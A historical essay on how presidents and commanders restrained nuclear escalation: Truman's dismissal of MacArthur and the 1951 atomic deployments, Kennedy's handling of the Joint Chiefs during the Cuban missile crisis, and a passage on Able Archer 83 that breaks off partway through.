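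Much of the pressure to escalate then eased as the military position improved. The Chiefs had sent Collins to Korea in December, and he reported that the position was serious but not critical. In January he went back with Vandenberg to judge the condition of the troops, because officials in Washington no longer trusted MacArthur's descriptions. The main American army in Korea, under its new commander, Lt. Gen. Matthew Ridgway, stopped retreating and began to advance. By 6 February the Chiefs and the State Department agreed that the best outcome was a ceasefire that restored the prewar border. Bradley now said the Chiefs had meant the blockade only if China drove UN forces out, although the memorandum had also provided for one once the front was stable.

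The Chiefs' opposition to a wider war thus depended partly on not losing the existing one. If Ridgway's army had collapsed in January, Truman's military advisers might well have united in recommending retaliation against China. The visits to Korea helped because they gave him evidence from someone other than MacArthur before he had to choose between evacuation and escalation.

### Orders about what a general may say

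MacArthur mostly argued his case through official channels, as he was entitled to do, but he caused trouble when he argued it in public. On 1 December a magazine published an interview in which he called the ban on attacking Chinese bases "an enormous handicap, without precedent in military history".

Truman responded with an order requiring officials to clear statements on foreign policy with the State Department and those on military policy with the Defense Department. The order was dated 5 December, and the Chiefs passed it to overseas commanders on the 6th. The government addressed it to the whole executive branch to avoid singling out MacArthur. Pearlman thinks its usual name, "the gag order", makes it sound stronger than it was. A follow-up message two days later offered commanders help with clearance "when you are in doubt", though MacArthur rarely admitted doubt, and assured them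 that they could still give speeches.

The order worked for about two months. On 9 December MacArthur submitted a communiqué for clearance, and the Chiefs told him to leave politics out of future ones. In mid-February he began publicly criticising the limits on the war again. Nobody punished him, perhaps because the war was going better.

In March 1951 the administration drafted an offer of talks for Truman to make, and on the 20th the Joint Chiefs told MacArthur it was coming. On the 24th, while Washington was still clearing the text with its allies, MacArthur issued his own statement. He mocked China's military weakness, warned that a wider war would put the country at risk of collapse, and offered to meet the enemy commander in the field. Allied governments asked whether American policy had changed, and Truman never issued his offer. Evidence suggests that China would have ignored it,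 so MacArthur probably did not prevent a peace. But he had made a diplomatic decision that belonged to the president.

That day the Chiefs sent him a brief reminder that he must clear further statements under the December order. It came too late, because on 20 March he had already answered a letter from Joseph Martin, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives. In his reply he agreed with Martin about using Nationalist troops and wrote that "there is no substitute for victory". Martin read the reply aloud in the House on 5 April.

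### A secret order and nine atomic bombs

On the day Martin read the letter, the Joint Chiefs approved a draft order allowing the commander in the Far East to bomb air bases in Manchuria and on China's Shantung peninsula if aircraft from outside Korea made a major attack on UN forces. American intelligence had reported signs of a large Soviet intervention. British representatives objected to giving any commander such authority in advance and wanted governments to decide. Marshall, Acheson and Truman approved the draft anyway, on the understanding that the Chiefs would consult the president first if there was time.

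The Chiefs would normally have sent the order to MacArthur so that he could plan for it, but they did not tell him it existed. Bradley later explained that they feared MacArthur might "make a premature decision in carrying it out". They accepted the case for retaliation but did not trust MacArthur to judge whether an attack was major enough to justify it. Ridgway, who succeeded MacArthur, asked for the same authority on 27 April and got it the next day, with instructions to seek the Chiefs' advice before acting if at all possible.

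On 6 April 1951 Truman called in Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Truman told him that Soviet submarines were massed at Vladivostok and enemy aircraft were parked wingtip to wingtip in Manchuria, and that he was sending bombers and complete atomic weapons across the Pacific. He said this was not permission to drop the weapons, and promised to consult the National Security Council's special committee on atomic energy before deciding to do so. Dean then arranged to transfer nine bombs to the air force. They were the first complete bombs to leave the United States since 1945. In 1950 Truman had sent bombers to Britain and Guam with bomb parts, but without the nuclear cores.

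The law worked as Congress had written it. Civilian custody had kept atomic weapons away from the armed forces through the worst of the winter, and the president ended it for these nine bombs in one conversation with a civilian official. MacArthur would not have controlled them, since they went to the air force's Strategic Air Command. But once the military had the bombs, the remaining safeguards were the president's orders and the reliability of the officers who received those orders.

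### Why Truman waited to dismiss him

Truman later said he had decided to dismiss MacArthur after the statement of 24 March, but he did not tell his advisers. Acheson warned him that firing MacArthur would bring on the biggest fight of his administration, and that he needed the "unshakable support" of his civilian and military advisers. If Truman had acted alone, he would have looked like a politician punishing a war hero.

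That support took three days to assemble. On 6 April Harriman wanted MacArthur out at once. Marshall asked for time and worried about the effect on the military budget in Congress, while Bradley advised against immediate dismissal. On Sunday 8 April the Chiefs discussed the matter for nearly two hours, and each then told Marshall that MacArthur should go. Collins said the president was entitled to a commander whose views were closer to his government's policy. Sherman said that keeping the war limited required a commander "in whom we can confide and on whom we can rely". The Chiefs also feared that if MacArthur stayed, many Americans would conclude that civilians no longer controlled the military.

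The Chiefs objected that MacArthur took disagreements to the public, which sometimes revealed what they were planning not to do. They did not accuse him of disobedience, and Bradley wrote that there was little evidence that he had ever failed to carry out their direct orders. Truman told his advisers on 9 April that he would relieve MacArthur. A newspaper learned of the plan, so the White House gave reporters the news at one in the morning on the 11th instead of waiting for the secretary of the army to tell MacArthur in person. MacArthur heard from his wife, after an aide had heard the news on the radio.

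The Joint Chiefs' advice made it easier for Truman to defend his decision to dismiss MacArthur, because he could show that he had sided with the country's senior military advisers against one field commander. If Truman's own account is right, he did not base the decision on their advice. A president whose Joint Chiefs shared MacArthur's views could still have dismissed him, but would have been in a much weaker position afterwards.

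### Was Truman restraining the war or preparing to widen it?

The April decisions show that Truman did more than hold his generals back. Wellerstein finds from the records of 1948 that Truman had no intention of using the atomic bomb again, but three years later he sent complete bombs towards a war zone and approved attacks on China under certain conditions. The most direct evidence of what he said that day is Dean's diary, which the historian Roger Anders edited and published in *Forging the Atomic Shield* (1987). Taken at face value, the diary shows that Truman was preparing for a Soviet attack he thought might be close.

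Dingman doubts that the danger was so urgent. In its intelligence reports, MacArthur's headquarters called the enemy build-up ominous but did not say that an attack was imminent, and the CIA did not mention it in its daily memoranda to Truman. The bombers also waited on Guam instead of going on to Okinawa as first planned. Dingman thinks Truman had domestic reasons for sending the bombs as well. The Chiefs were reluctant to dismiss MacArthur, and by sending the bombs Truman showed that he objected to the general's public statements, not to hitting back. Possible atomic operations also strengthened the argument that Washington needed a commander it could trust.

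This explanation is plausible but rests largely on timing. Schnabel and Watson record the Chiefs' reasons for their advice as trust, responsiveness and civilian control, with no reference to the bombs. Dingman's account does fit the Chiefs' complaint that they could not share contingency plans with MacArthur.

The preparations continued after Truman dismissed MacArthur. Truman approved a second movement of bombers in late April, and Strategic Air Command sent a team to Tokyo to coordinate plans for possible atomic strikes. In June, reconnaissance aircraft flew over airfields in Manchuria and Shantung to collect target data. Dingman describes Ridgway's authority to retaliate as covering atomic strikes, whereas Schnabel and Watson mention only attacks on air bases. The bombers and their weapons returned home in late June, and Truman never sent nuclear-armed bombers abroad again.

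Truman's restraint and his preparations for a wider war were probably parts of one policy. He refused to be the first to extend the war beyond Korea, but he was ready to extend it if China or the Soviet Union did so. MacArthur, by contrast, wanted to attack China without waiting for a new provocation. Truman's policy was still dangerous, because a large air raid on UN forces could have set off strikes on China within hours, and the allies might have learned of them only afterwards.

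### The Senate hearings

Truman's approval rating had already fallen to 26% by mid-March. MacArthur came home to enormous parades and told Congress that the Joint Chiefs shared his views. Two Senate committees jointly questioned witnesses from 3 May to 25 June. The sessions were closed to the public, but the committees released transcripts after an admiral removed military secrets.

MacArthur's best evidence in his case for escalation was the Chiefs' memorandum of 12 January, which listed four of the measures he now recommended. He suggested that Marshall or Truman had overruled the Chiefs. Marshall replied that the Chiefs had written the memorandum when an evacuation of Korea was possible, and that the army's recovery had since made the measures unnecessary. Bradley added that the study behind it had considered the possibility of all-out war with China, but that the final version had left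 out the preamble explaining this.

Bradley testified that MacArthur's strategy would involve the country in "the wrong war, at the wrong place, at the wrong time". Collins, Vandenberg and Sherman backed him. Vandenberg said that he was running a "shoestring air force" and could not let it be used up on Manchuria. The hearings came too late to restrain MacArthur, but they made it much harder for his supporters to present the dispute as one between soldiers and politicians. Eight of the 26 senators were unpersuaded and issued a report that praised MacArthur and criticised the administration.

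The public also heard only part of the administration's case. Marshall told the senators at least eleven times that the United States would retaliate if the enemy widened the war. Dingman notes that the chairman, Richard Russell, and four other members also sat on the congressional committee on atomic energy, so they knew about the bombs in the Pacific.

When a senator asked Bradley what he had said at the White House on 6 April, Bradley declined to answer because he had spoken as a confidential adviser. The committees argued over this for two days and then voted by a large majority to support him. At that meeting, Bradley had advised against dismissing MacArthur immediately. If he had expected to repeat his advice before the Senate, he might have been less willing to disagree with the president.

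## How did Kennedy hold off the air strike on Cuba in 1962?

Gen. Omar Bradley refused in 1951 to tell the Senate what he had privately advised Truman. In 1962, President Kennedy secretly taped his advisers, most of whom also thought they were speaking in private. The tapes are better evidence than the memoirs, which participants wrote after they knew how the crisis had ended. The best-known memoir is *Thirteen Days* (1969), by Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general. Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, edited it after Robert Kennedy's death and admitted in 1989 that he had cut the clearest evidence of a deal over American missiles in Turkey. The tapes also have limits, because Kennedy knew when the recorder was running and some of the most important conversations took place in rooms without one.

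On 14 October 1962 a U-2 photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba that could reach Washington. Kennedy learned of them on the 16th and called in about a dozen officials, a group he formally named the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm, on the 22nd. Its members included Dean Rusk, the secretary of state; Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense; McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser; and Gen. Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The other Chiefs were not members and met at the Pentagon. Taylor took their views to the White House and reported back to them. The transcripts of the Chiefs' meetings have apparently not survived, but notes taken from them in 1976 have.

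### An air strike comes first

Kennedy at first wanted to bomb the missiles. Near the end of the first meeting, he listed a strike on the missile sites alone, a wider air strike and an invasion, and said, "We're certainly going to do number one." The JFK Library has published the transcript, and Taylor noted the same certainty in the State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 16* (1962). Rusk had described another option, which was to alert U.S. allies and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, first. But Bundy asked whether the president had already decided against a political approach.

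The air force was not ready to strike that day. In the evening, McNamara said crews needed new photographs and target folders, so the earliest practical date was Saturday the 20th. Taylor wanted two or three more days of photography and saw "no hurry in our book". The military's preparations therefore gave Kennedy some of his time to think.

Secrecy also helped Kennedy hold off the air strike. If news of the missiles had leaked, Congress and the press would have demanded action at once, and the Soviets might have hidden the missiles or made them ready to fire. Kennedy thought the secret would last two or three days, and McNamara guessed a week. Bundy suggested describing the meetings as budget reviews, and Kennedy kept to his public schedule, including campaign trips to Connecticut and the Midwest. The secret lasted six days, until Kennedy announced the discovery on television.

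The Joint Chiefs opposed the narrow strike that Kennedy preferred. According to the University of Virginia Press transcript of the evening meeting, Taylor reported that they would rather take no military action than hit only the missiles, because other weapons in Cuba could then be used to attack the United States. Kennedy thought a larger attack was more likely to start a larger war. "Let's not let the Chiefs knock us out on this one," he told Taylor. The Chiefs largely did knock out the narrow strike, because their insistence on a much bigger operation made force look more dangerous to Kennedy, who had been ready to use it on a small scale.

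McNamara complained that nobody had worked out what would follow an attack. He said he did not know "what kind of a world we live in after we have struck Cuba". He asked the State and Defense Departments to write down the alternatives and their likely consequences that night, including both views where they disagreed. He also suggested a blockade to keep out more weapons, but he conceded that it had major defects, and hardly anyone took up the idea at that point.

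The same evening, Kennedy puzzled over Khrushchev's motives. He said it was as if the United States had put a large number of such missiles in Turkey, which would be "goddamn dangerous". "Well, we did, Mr. President," Bundy replied. The United States had about fifteen nuclear-armed Jupiter missiles in Turkey and others in Italy.

### The Joint Chiefs make their case

By the night of 18 October most of Kennedy's advisers had come to favor a blockade, even though new photographs that morning had made the threat look worse by showing sites for missiles with twice the range. They had spent two days discussing how a small attack might grow. Rusk read out a note by Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, who called the belief in a limited, quick action "an illusion" that would lead step by step to total war with Cuba. Robert Kennedy pointed out that they could bomb the missiles later if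 they had to, but could not take back an attack that proved unnecessary. Late that night the president said in a recorded summary that opinion had "obviously switched" from a first strike to a blockade.

The next morning Taylor told the other Chiefs which way Kennedy was leaning. They agreed to recommend a surprise attack on a comprehensive list of targets, with two hours' notice to the British prime minister, according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 19*. They then took their recommendation to the White House.

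The tape of that meeting, transcribed in *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001), begins with Taylor's summary of the Chiefs' position. Kennedy then set out the problem as he saw it, speaking mostly about Berlin. American, British and French troops held West Berlin, deep inside East Germany, and could not have defended it for long against the Soviet army. Kennedy said an attack on Cuba would give Khrushchev "a clear line to take Berlin", just as the Soviets had crushed Hungary in 1956 while Britain was fighting Egypt. He said European allies would blame the Americans for losing the city over Cuba, and that he would have only one alternative left, "which is to fire nuclear weapons".

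Taylor had confirmed that last step the day before. Robert Kennedy asked what the United States would do if the Soviets overran the troops in Berlin, and Taylor answered, "Go to general war," according to the History News Network.

Gen. Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, drew the opposite conclusion about Berlin. He argued that if the United States did nothing in Cuba, the Soviets would think they had the Americans on the run and push harder on Berlin. If the United States attacked Cuba and warned that it would fight for Berlin, they would back off, as he believed they had when American marines landed in Lebanon in 1958. He expected a blockade to drift into war on worse terms and called it "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich", the 1938 agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia. The comparison was also a personal insult, since Kennedy's father had supported appeasement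 as ambassador in London.

Neither Kennedy nor LeMay could prove his view of Khrushchev. If Kennedy was too worried about Berlin, a blockade would lose time and let more missiles become ready, but an air strike could lead to nuclear war within days if LeMay was too confident.

LeMay also warned that during a blockade the missiles would "disappear into the woods", where American aircraft could not find them. Naftali and Zelikow point out that the missiles were far too large to move into dense woods, especially with their equipment, but American officials took several more days to realise this. Until then, the mistake made it seem urgent to attack while the missiles were in the open. Taylor made a version of the argument the next day, when he said this was the last chance to destroy the missiles.

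Kennedy asked the Chiefs what reprisal they expected, how well an air strike worked against a missile base and when they could be ready, but he never told them they were wrong about the military facts. When LeMay told him he was in "a pretty bad fix", Kennedy answered, "You're in there with me." On timing, LeMay said they could attack on Sunday the 21st but would prefer Tuesday.

Gen. David Shoup, the commandant of the marines, raised the most useful doubt. He wondered how to explain attacking Cuba over these missiles when the Soviet Union had long aimed far more at the United States. Kennedy returned to the point several times. But Shoup did not oppose using force. After the president left, with the recorder still running, Shoup told LeMay that he agreed with him "a hundred percent" and complained about doing things "piecemeal".

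The Chiefs did have some effect. Naftali and Zelikow think Kennedy may have come out of the meeting less sure of the blockade. Bundy had changed his mind overnight and now wanted an air strike, and Kennedy asked him to keep that option open while the president was away campaigning. Civilian control meant Kennedy could hear the Chiefs' full case and still put off a decision.

### Two plans on paper

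While Kennedy was in the Midwest, his advisers argued all day at the State Department. Bundy, Taylor, the CIA director John McCone and the treasury secretary Douglas Dillon wanted an air strike, as did Dean Acheson, who had been Truman's secretary of state. McNamara wanted a blockade. Rusk proposed that they split into groups to write up each plan in detail, an arrangement close to what political scientists call multiple advocacy.

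Some advisers worked on plans they did not favor. Taylor told the Chiefs that Robert Kennedy was in the attack group, although Kennedy had said that day that a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor was not in the American tradition. At the Pentagon, Adm. George Anderson, the head of the navy, led the blockade team. The State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20* records his objection that a blockade would be locking the barn door after the horse was stolen. McNamara joined the team planning the surprise attack. Someone who opposes a plan may write a weak one on purpose, but Anderson had good reason not to, because his ships would have to carry it out.

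Kennedy cut short his trip and met the National Security Council on the afternoon of the 20th. He received both plans in writing, as the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) record. McNamara presented the blockade and began with its drawbacks. He said it would be slow and cause political trouble at home, and might make the United States look weak. In its favour, he said it would cause the least trouble with allies and avoid a sudden move that might provoke the Soviets into general war. He estimated that an air strike would destroy at most two-thirds of the missiles and kill several thousand Russians.

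The missiles had also become more dangerous to attack. On the 16th McNamara had insisted that any strike come before they were operational, because otherwise crews might launch any that survived. Now the CIA reported that sixteen were operational. For McNamara, the days spent deliberating had weakened the case for a strike, but Taylor thought attacking the missiles was still less risky than leaving them there.

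The two sides were closer than their plans suggested. McCone and Dillon would accept a blockade if a strike followed within about 72 hours, unless the Soviets gave way. Robert Kennedy liked a similar combination. The president chose the blockade and ordered preparations for a strike on the missiles by Monday or Tuesday. Advisers who wanted to bomb Cuba could therefore support the blockade as a first step, and the president did not yet have to decide what to do if it failed.

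Kennedy told Taylor that he knew the Chiefs were unhappy and trusted that they would support him. Taylor replied that they were against the decision but would back him completely. Taylor told his colleagues afterwards that it had not been "one of our better days".

On Sunday the 21st Kennedy questioned Gen. Walter Sweeney, whose Tactical Air Command would carry out the strike. Taylor told Kennedy that the strike would destroy at best 90% of the known missiles. Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962) record that the Americans had located only about 30 of an estimated 48 missiles. At best, therefore, a strike would destroy about 27 and leave about 21.

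The operation had also grown. On the 17th planners had thought 52 sorties (flights by single aircraft) would be enough to hit the missiles and nuclear storage sites. Sweeney now wanted about 350 to hit the missile sites and suppress the defences around them, and 500 if he also had to destroy the Soviet bombers and fighters. Planners kept finding targets and adding escorts. "You are defeating yourselves with your own cleverness, gentlemen," Taylor told the Chiefs after one such revision.

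The State Department's *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense* records that everyone at the Sunday meeting agreed that military action must end in an invasion and occupation of Cuba. Kennedy had chosen the blockade the day before Sweeney's briefing, though the briefing is sometimes treated as the moment that ruled out the strike. He still kept the strike open as an option afterwards, telling Sweeney to be ready on Monday morning or at any time that week.

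Kennedy also worried that if the Soviets answered an attack on Cuba by hitting the Jupiter missiles in Turkey or Italy, crews there might fire back. He asked for assurance that nobody would launch a Jupiter without his permission, even after a nuclear attack on the missiles. The State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21* show that the Chiefs opposed any further steps. They thought existing orders were sufficient, but Kennedy had the Pentagon send a new instruction.

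Kennedy announced the blockade on the evening of 22 October, calling it a "quarantine". He turned down LeMay's air strike, but not everything LeMay wanted. According to the National Security Archive, LeMay also proposed putting Strategic Air Command, which controlled most American nuclear weapons, at maximum readiness. The command did so by moving to the alert level one step short of nuclear war.

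### The longest day

The blockade kept out new missiles but could not remove those already in Cuba, where work on the sites continued. On 26 October Khrushchev wrote privately to Kennedy and, according to the *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts*, vaguely offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning Moscow broadcast a second message, which also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey.

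Kennedy thought much of the world would see trading the Jupiter missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba as a fair exchange. McNamara had already said on October 20 that the United States might have to give up the Jupiters, and Kennedy had agreed that he might discuss it later. But most of ExComm now objected that giving in publicly under threat would look like selling out Turkey, a NATO ally. Taylor told the Chiefs that the president was "seized with the idea" of a trade and seemed to be "the only one in favor of it". According to a JFK Library record of the discussion, Kennedy warned that the Europeans did not realise he might have to choose between invading Cuba and taking the missiles out of Turkey.

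At the Pentagon, the Chiefs were drafting a recommendation to attack. The State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27* show how much the wording depended on who was in the room. LeMay wanted to strike on Sunday or Monday. McNamara said he would not accept a recommendation to attack now, but would accept one to strike after "a reasonable period of time" if work on the missiles did not stop. Soon after he left for the White House, the Chiefs put a date back in the recommendation. The paper Taylor read to ExComm that afternoon called for an air strike no later than Monday the 29th, unless there was proof that the Soviets were dismantling the missiles, and for forces to be ready to invade afterwards.

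A participant recalled in Time that the attack would have involved 1,080 sorties on the first day, with 180,000 troops ready to invade. McNamara told ExComm that hitting the missiles, fighters and anti-aircraft sites would take 500 sorties. The larger number probably includes other targets or repeat attacks, but it comes from a later account.

Then news came that a U-2 was missing over Cuba and that the Soviets had shot it down. On the 23rd ExComm had agreed that the air force should answer such an attack by bombing the site responsible. But Kennedy had kept the decision to strike for himself, and McNamara could make it only if nobody could reach the president. Without that restriction, the air force could have bombed Cuba under a plan agreed four days earlier, before anyone discussed Khrushchev's offer. Kennedy put off retaliation to see whether Khrushchev replied. If Soviet or Cuban gunners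 fired on American aircraft again the next day, he was prepared to consider destroying all the anti-aircraft missile sites.

Kennedy's refusal to retaliate for the U-2 was less defiant than it looks, because the Chiefs' notes show that some of the generals also had doubts about a small attack. When Taylor asked them that evening whether to destroy a single site, LeMay said no, telling him, "We have little to gain and a lot to lose." Gen. Earle Wheeler, the head of the army, feared that Khrushchev might fire a missile in reply. Taylor said that they had wanted retaliation on the 23rd, although the note-taker thought he had misremembered. LeMay's answer was consistent with his wish to destroy everything on Monday, since a small attack on Saturday would have warned the Soviets. Kennedy's refusal to set a date for the full attack therefore mattered more than his refusal to retaliate.

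### A private deal over Turkey

Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, knew Khrushchev personally. On 27 October he told Kennedy that there was still a chance of a settlement without trading away the missiles in Turkey, because Khrushchev mainly needed to be able to say he had saved Cuba from invasion. Kennedy agreed to answer Khrushchev's first message and promised not to invade if the missiles left Cuba. Although Thompson had opposed the Turkey trade, he gave the president a reason to believe that one more offer might work, and he did so with more authority than the Chiefs or McNamara could.

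That evening Kennedy met in the Oval Office with a few advisers, including his brother, Rusk, McNamara, Bundy and Thompson. Rusk suggested telling the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would leave Turkey once the crisis was over, as long as Moscow did not present this as part of a bargain. The group agreed to keep the offer secret, even from the ExComm members who were not there, among them Taylor and McCone.

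Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin at the Justice Department that night. He said that time was short and that the United States would fire back if the Soviets kept shooting at its aircraft. He offered the promise not to invade, then added that the missiles in Turkey would be gone in four or five months. The next day, Khrushchev announced on the radio that he would withdraw his missiles from Cuba. The Jupiters left Turkey by the following April.

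The private channel through Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, had not been reliable until then. On October 16 Kennedy had complained that Dobrynin was either lying or ignorant, because he had assured Robert Kennedy that the Soviets would not put such missiles in Cuba. Robert Kennedy thought Dobrynin didn't know. The channel's reliability depended on what each government told its representative, but both sides needed a way to make offers they could deny. Kennedy could use it to make Khrushchev an offer he could not have made in front of NATO, Congress or his own Joint Chiefs.

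The secrecy also led the public and many officials to believe for decades that Kennedy had won by firmness alone, which is a poor lesson for anyone facing a similar crisis.

The deal may not have been necessary. Soviet records suggest that Khrushchev had already decided to accept Kennedy's public terms when Dobrynin's report reached him. It is also uncertain how much further Kennedy would have gone. Rusk said in 1987 that the president had prepared a fallback: the head of the United Nations would publicly propose the Turkish trade, and Kennedy would accept it. If Rusk remembered correctly, Kennedy had an alternative to invasion, which counts against the view that he would probably have invaded if Khrushchev had refused.

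### Did ExComm change Kennedy's mind?

The favourable account of ExComm is that its members talked the president out of a rash attack by arguing freely and writing up rival plans. Sceptics think Kennedy had already made up his mind and used the meetings to win the others' support. Elizabeth Cohn's chapter in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited* (Nathan, 1992) describes how Kennedy built consensus in ExComm after he had decided on the blockade.

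On 16 October Kennedy said on tape that he would at least bomb the missiles, so he cannot have entered the first meeting with a blockade in mind. Two days later he preferred one. In between, he heard McNamara on the consequences of an attack, Bohlen's warning and the Chiefs' objections to a small strike. He also spoke to people outside the group and had a long meeting with the Soviet foreign minister, who talked mostly about Berlin. We can't tell how much each of these influenced him, but the group proposed the blockade he chose.

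The sceptics' account fits better from the night of 18 October. Taylor told the Chiefs that Kennedy already showed a preference for the blockade, and Robert Kennedy argued for it at the State Department after talking to his brother. The president still had doubts on the 19th, as his request to Bundy shows, but by the 22nd he was asking for "strong arguments to explain why we have to act as we are acting", according to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 507th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962).

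Kennedy also benefited from winning the group's consent. Truman had needed the Joint Chiefs' support before he dismissed MacArthur, and Kennedy would have found it much harder to hold to a blockade if Taylor or McCone had told Congress that he had rejected the only plan that could work. The two days of drafting gave supporters of an air strike a fair hearing, which probably made it easier for them to accept defeat.

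On the 27th, however, Kennedy got his way on the settlement by leaving most of ExComm out of the final discussion. Most of its members opposed a trade, and he would probably have lost a vote. A president who wanted to escalate could have used the same technique.

### What Khrushchev turned down

Kennedy's restraint would not have been enough if Khrushchev had chosen to fight. Khrushchev had created the crisis by sending the missiles, but he too rejected advice to widen it. When Vasily Kuznetsov, a deputy foreign minister, proposed answering the blockade with pressure on West Berlin, Khrushchev sharply told him to keep such advice to himself, according to Khrushchev's aide Oleg Troyanovsky. Kennedy's main argument against the air strike was that Khrushchev would respond by moving on Berlin. Kennedy may still have been right, because Khrushchev was responding to a blockade and not to an air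 strike that had killed thousands of Soviet soldiers.

On the night of 26–27 October Fidel Castro wrote to Khrushchev that if the Americans invaded Cuba, the Soviet Union should use nuclear weapons against them first. Khrushchev replied on the 30th that this would have started a thermonuclear war. The proposal was probably not hard to refuse. Khrushchev had told his colleagues on the 25th that he was willing to remove the missiles in return for a promise not to invade, and Castro had no authority over Soviet forces. Khrushchev did not consult Castro about the withdrawal, and Castro learned of it from the news.

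Soviet officers in Cuba had the means to do what Castro wanted. According to Time, there were 162 Soviet nuclear warheads on the island, a fact Washington did not learn for thirty years. About a hundred were for short-range weapons that could have hit an invasion force or the American base at Guantánamo Bay. McCone had acknowledged on the 20th that he did not know whether any warheads had arrived. McNamara thought there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet personnel in Cuba, but there were about 42,000.

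McNamara said on the first morning that he would strongly advise against an air attack if he saw a warhead at a working launcher. Nobody in ExComm could make this argument, the strongest against the strike, because U.S. intelligence had not confirmed that there were warheads in Cuba. Better intelligence might have made the attack easier to refuse, although LeMay could have used it to argue for hitting the warheads before crews fitted them to the missiles.

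On the 22nd, while waiting for Kennedy's speech, Soviet leaders discussed letting their commander in Cuba use short-range nuclear weapons against an invasion. They decided instead to forbid him to use any nuclear weapon, and repeated the ban on the 27th. Moscow, like Washington, kept the decision at the top, but it relied on officers to obey, and those who shot down the U-2 that day had disobeyed their orders.

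The story of the nuclear torpedo on the submarine B-59 is less certain than many accounts suggest. It comes mainly from Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-intercept team on board and told it publicly about forty years later. In his version, Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine group's chief of staff, helped calm the captain. Other Soviet submariners have questioned whether the captain ever ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. Arkhipov described a different danger, after B-59 surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired near it. A captain could easily have taken that for an attack, dived and fired back. The US Navy did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear weapon.

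## What stopped a matching alert during Able Archer in 1983?

In November 1983, while NATO was rehearsing a nuclear war, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Lt. Gen. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe, advised his commander, Gen. Billy Minter, not to raise American readiness in response, and Minter did not raise it. Minter had discretion over his force's alert level, and no rule obliged him to match the Soviet alert. The published records do not mention anyone who urged him to match it, so this case differs from those of Truman and Kennedy, who overruled advisers who wanted to escalate.

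### A rehearsal of nuclear release

Able Archer 83 was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters practise exchanging messages and orders, mostly without moving troops. NATO held one every autumn to rehearse its nuclear release procedures, the steps by which commanders request permission to use nuclear weapons and pass the order down. *The War Scare That Wasn't*, by the historian Simon Miles, summarises the 1983 script, in which wars in Iran, Syria and Yemen drew in the superpowers, Soviet troops invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, and on 4 November they crossed into West Germany using chemical weapons.

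In the scenario that the National Security Archive (2016) published, NATO's leaders allowed limited use of nuclear weapons on 9 November. This failed to stop the advance, so commanders asked for further strikes. They got approval on the afternoon of the 10th and carried out the strikes the next morning, according to Unredacted's *The Able Archer 83 War Scare* (2013). The exercise then ended. The nuclear rehearsal ran from 7 to 11 November, but some sources date its start earlier because they count the fictional war that led up to it.

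NATO had also changed the exercise that year. The National Security Archive (2025), a nonprofit group in Washington that collects declassified documents, quotes a British intelligence report of March 1984 on the changes. NATO had substantially revised its message formats, and messages sent before the exercise moved imaginary forces from normal readiness through several stages to general alert. In earlier years the forces had started at general alert. The Archive suggests that a Soviet listener in 1983 could therefore have heard something closer to a real build-up. However, Miles writes that the National Security Council kept President Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise to make clear that it was only a rehearsal.

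### Soviet fears of a surprise attack

The most senior Soviet commanders had lived through Germany's surprise attack in 1941. In 1983 they were expecting the United States to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, from where the missiles could strike Soviet territory quickly. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and in October American troops invaded Grenada. Soviet leaders also knew that an exercise could hide an attack, because they had used Warsaw Pact exercises as cover to send troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968.

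The KGB and its allies looked for signs of a coming nuclear strike in a project called RYaN, after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". The signs included unusually full car parks at government offices, large blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock. A computer was supposed to combine the reports. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an outside panel that advised the White House, describes a related computer model. This model was meant to warn when Soviet strength had fallen so far that a pre-emptive attack might be justified. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that it weighted 40,000 factors and put Soviet power at 45% of America's by 1984.

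Miles doubts that this system influenced anyone in November 1983. East German files show that the services did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986. A month before Able Archer, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the "central and fundamental decisions" about the project were still to come. Many officials also distrusted the computer. Vadim Zagladin, a senior Communist Party official, pointed out that American warning systems had mistaken flocks of geese for Soviet attacks.

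But RYaN could spread alarm without a working computer. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London secretly working for the British, said Moscow required its stations abroad to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. Officers in Moscow who did not know this could think the reports confirmed their fears.

### What Perroots knew on 5 November

Perroots described his decision in a January 1989 memorandum, which the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume IV* (2021) reprinted. He remembered no unusual tension in Europe before the exercise. He found it a little strange that Soviet listening units had stayed in the field after NATO's earlier autumn manoeuvres, but they were always interested in nuclear release messages.

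On the morning of 5 November he read in a report from the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on heightened alert on the evening of the 2nd. Command posts were to have extra staff around the clock, and each regiment was to arm one squadron and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If the order applied to every regiment, at least 108 aircraft were on alert.

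One squadron at Neuruppin asked to leave off its radar-jamming pods because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts inferred that the crews were loading a combination of weapons they had never carried before, which suggested live ammunition for war. Perroots attributes this detail to "subsequent" reporting and does not date it, so he may not have had it on the 5th.

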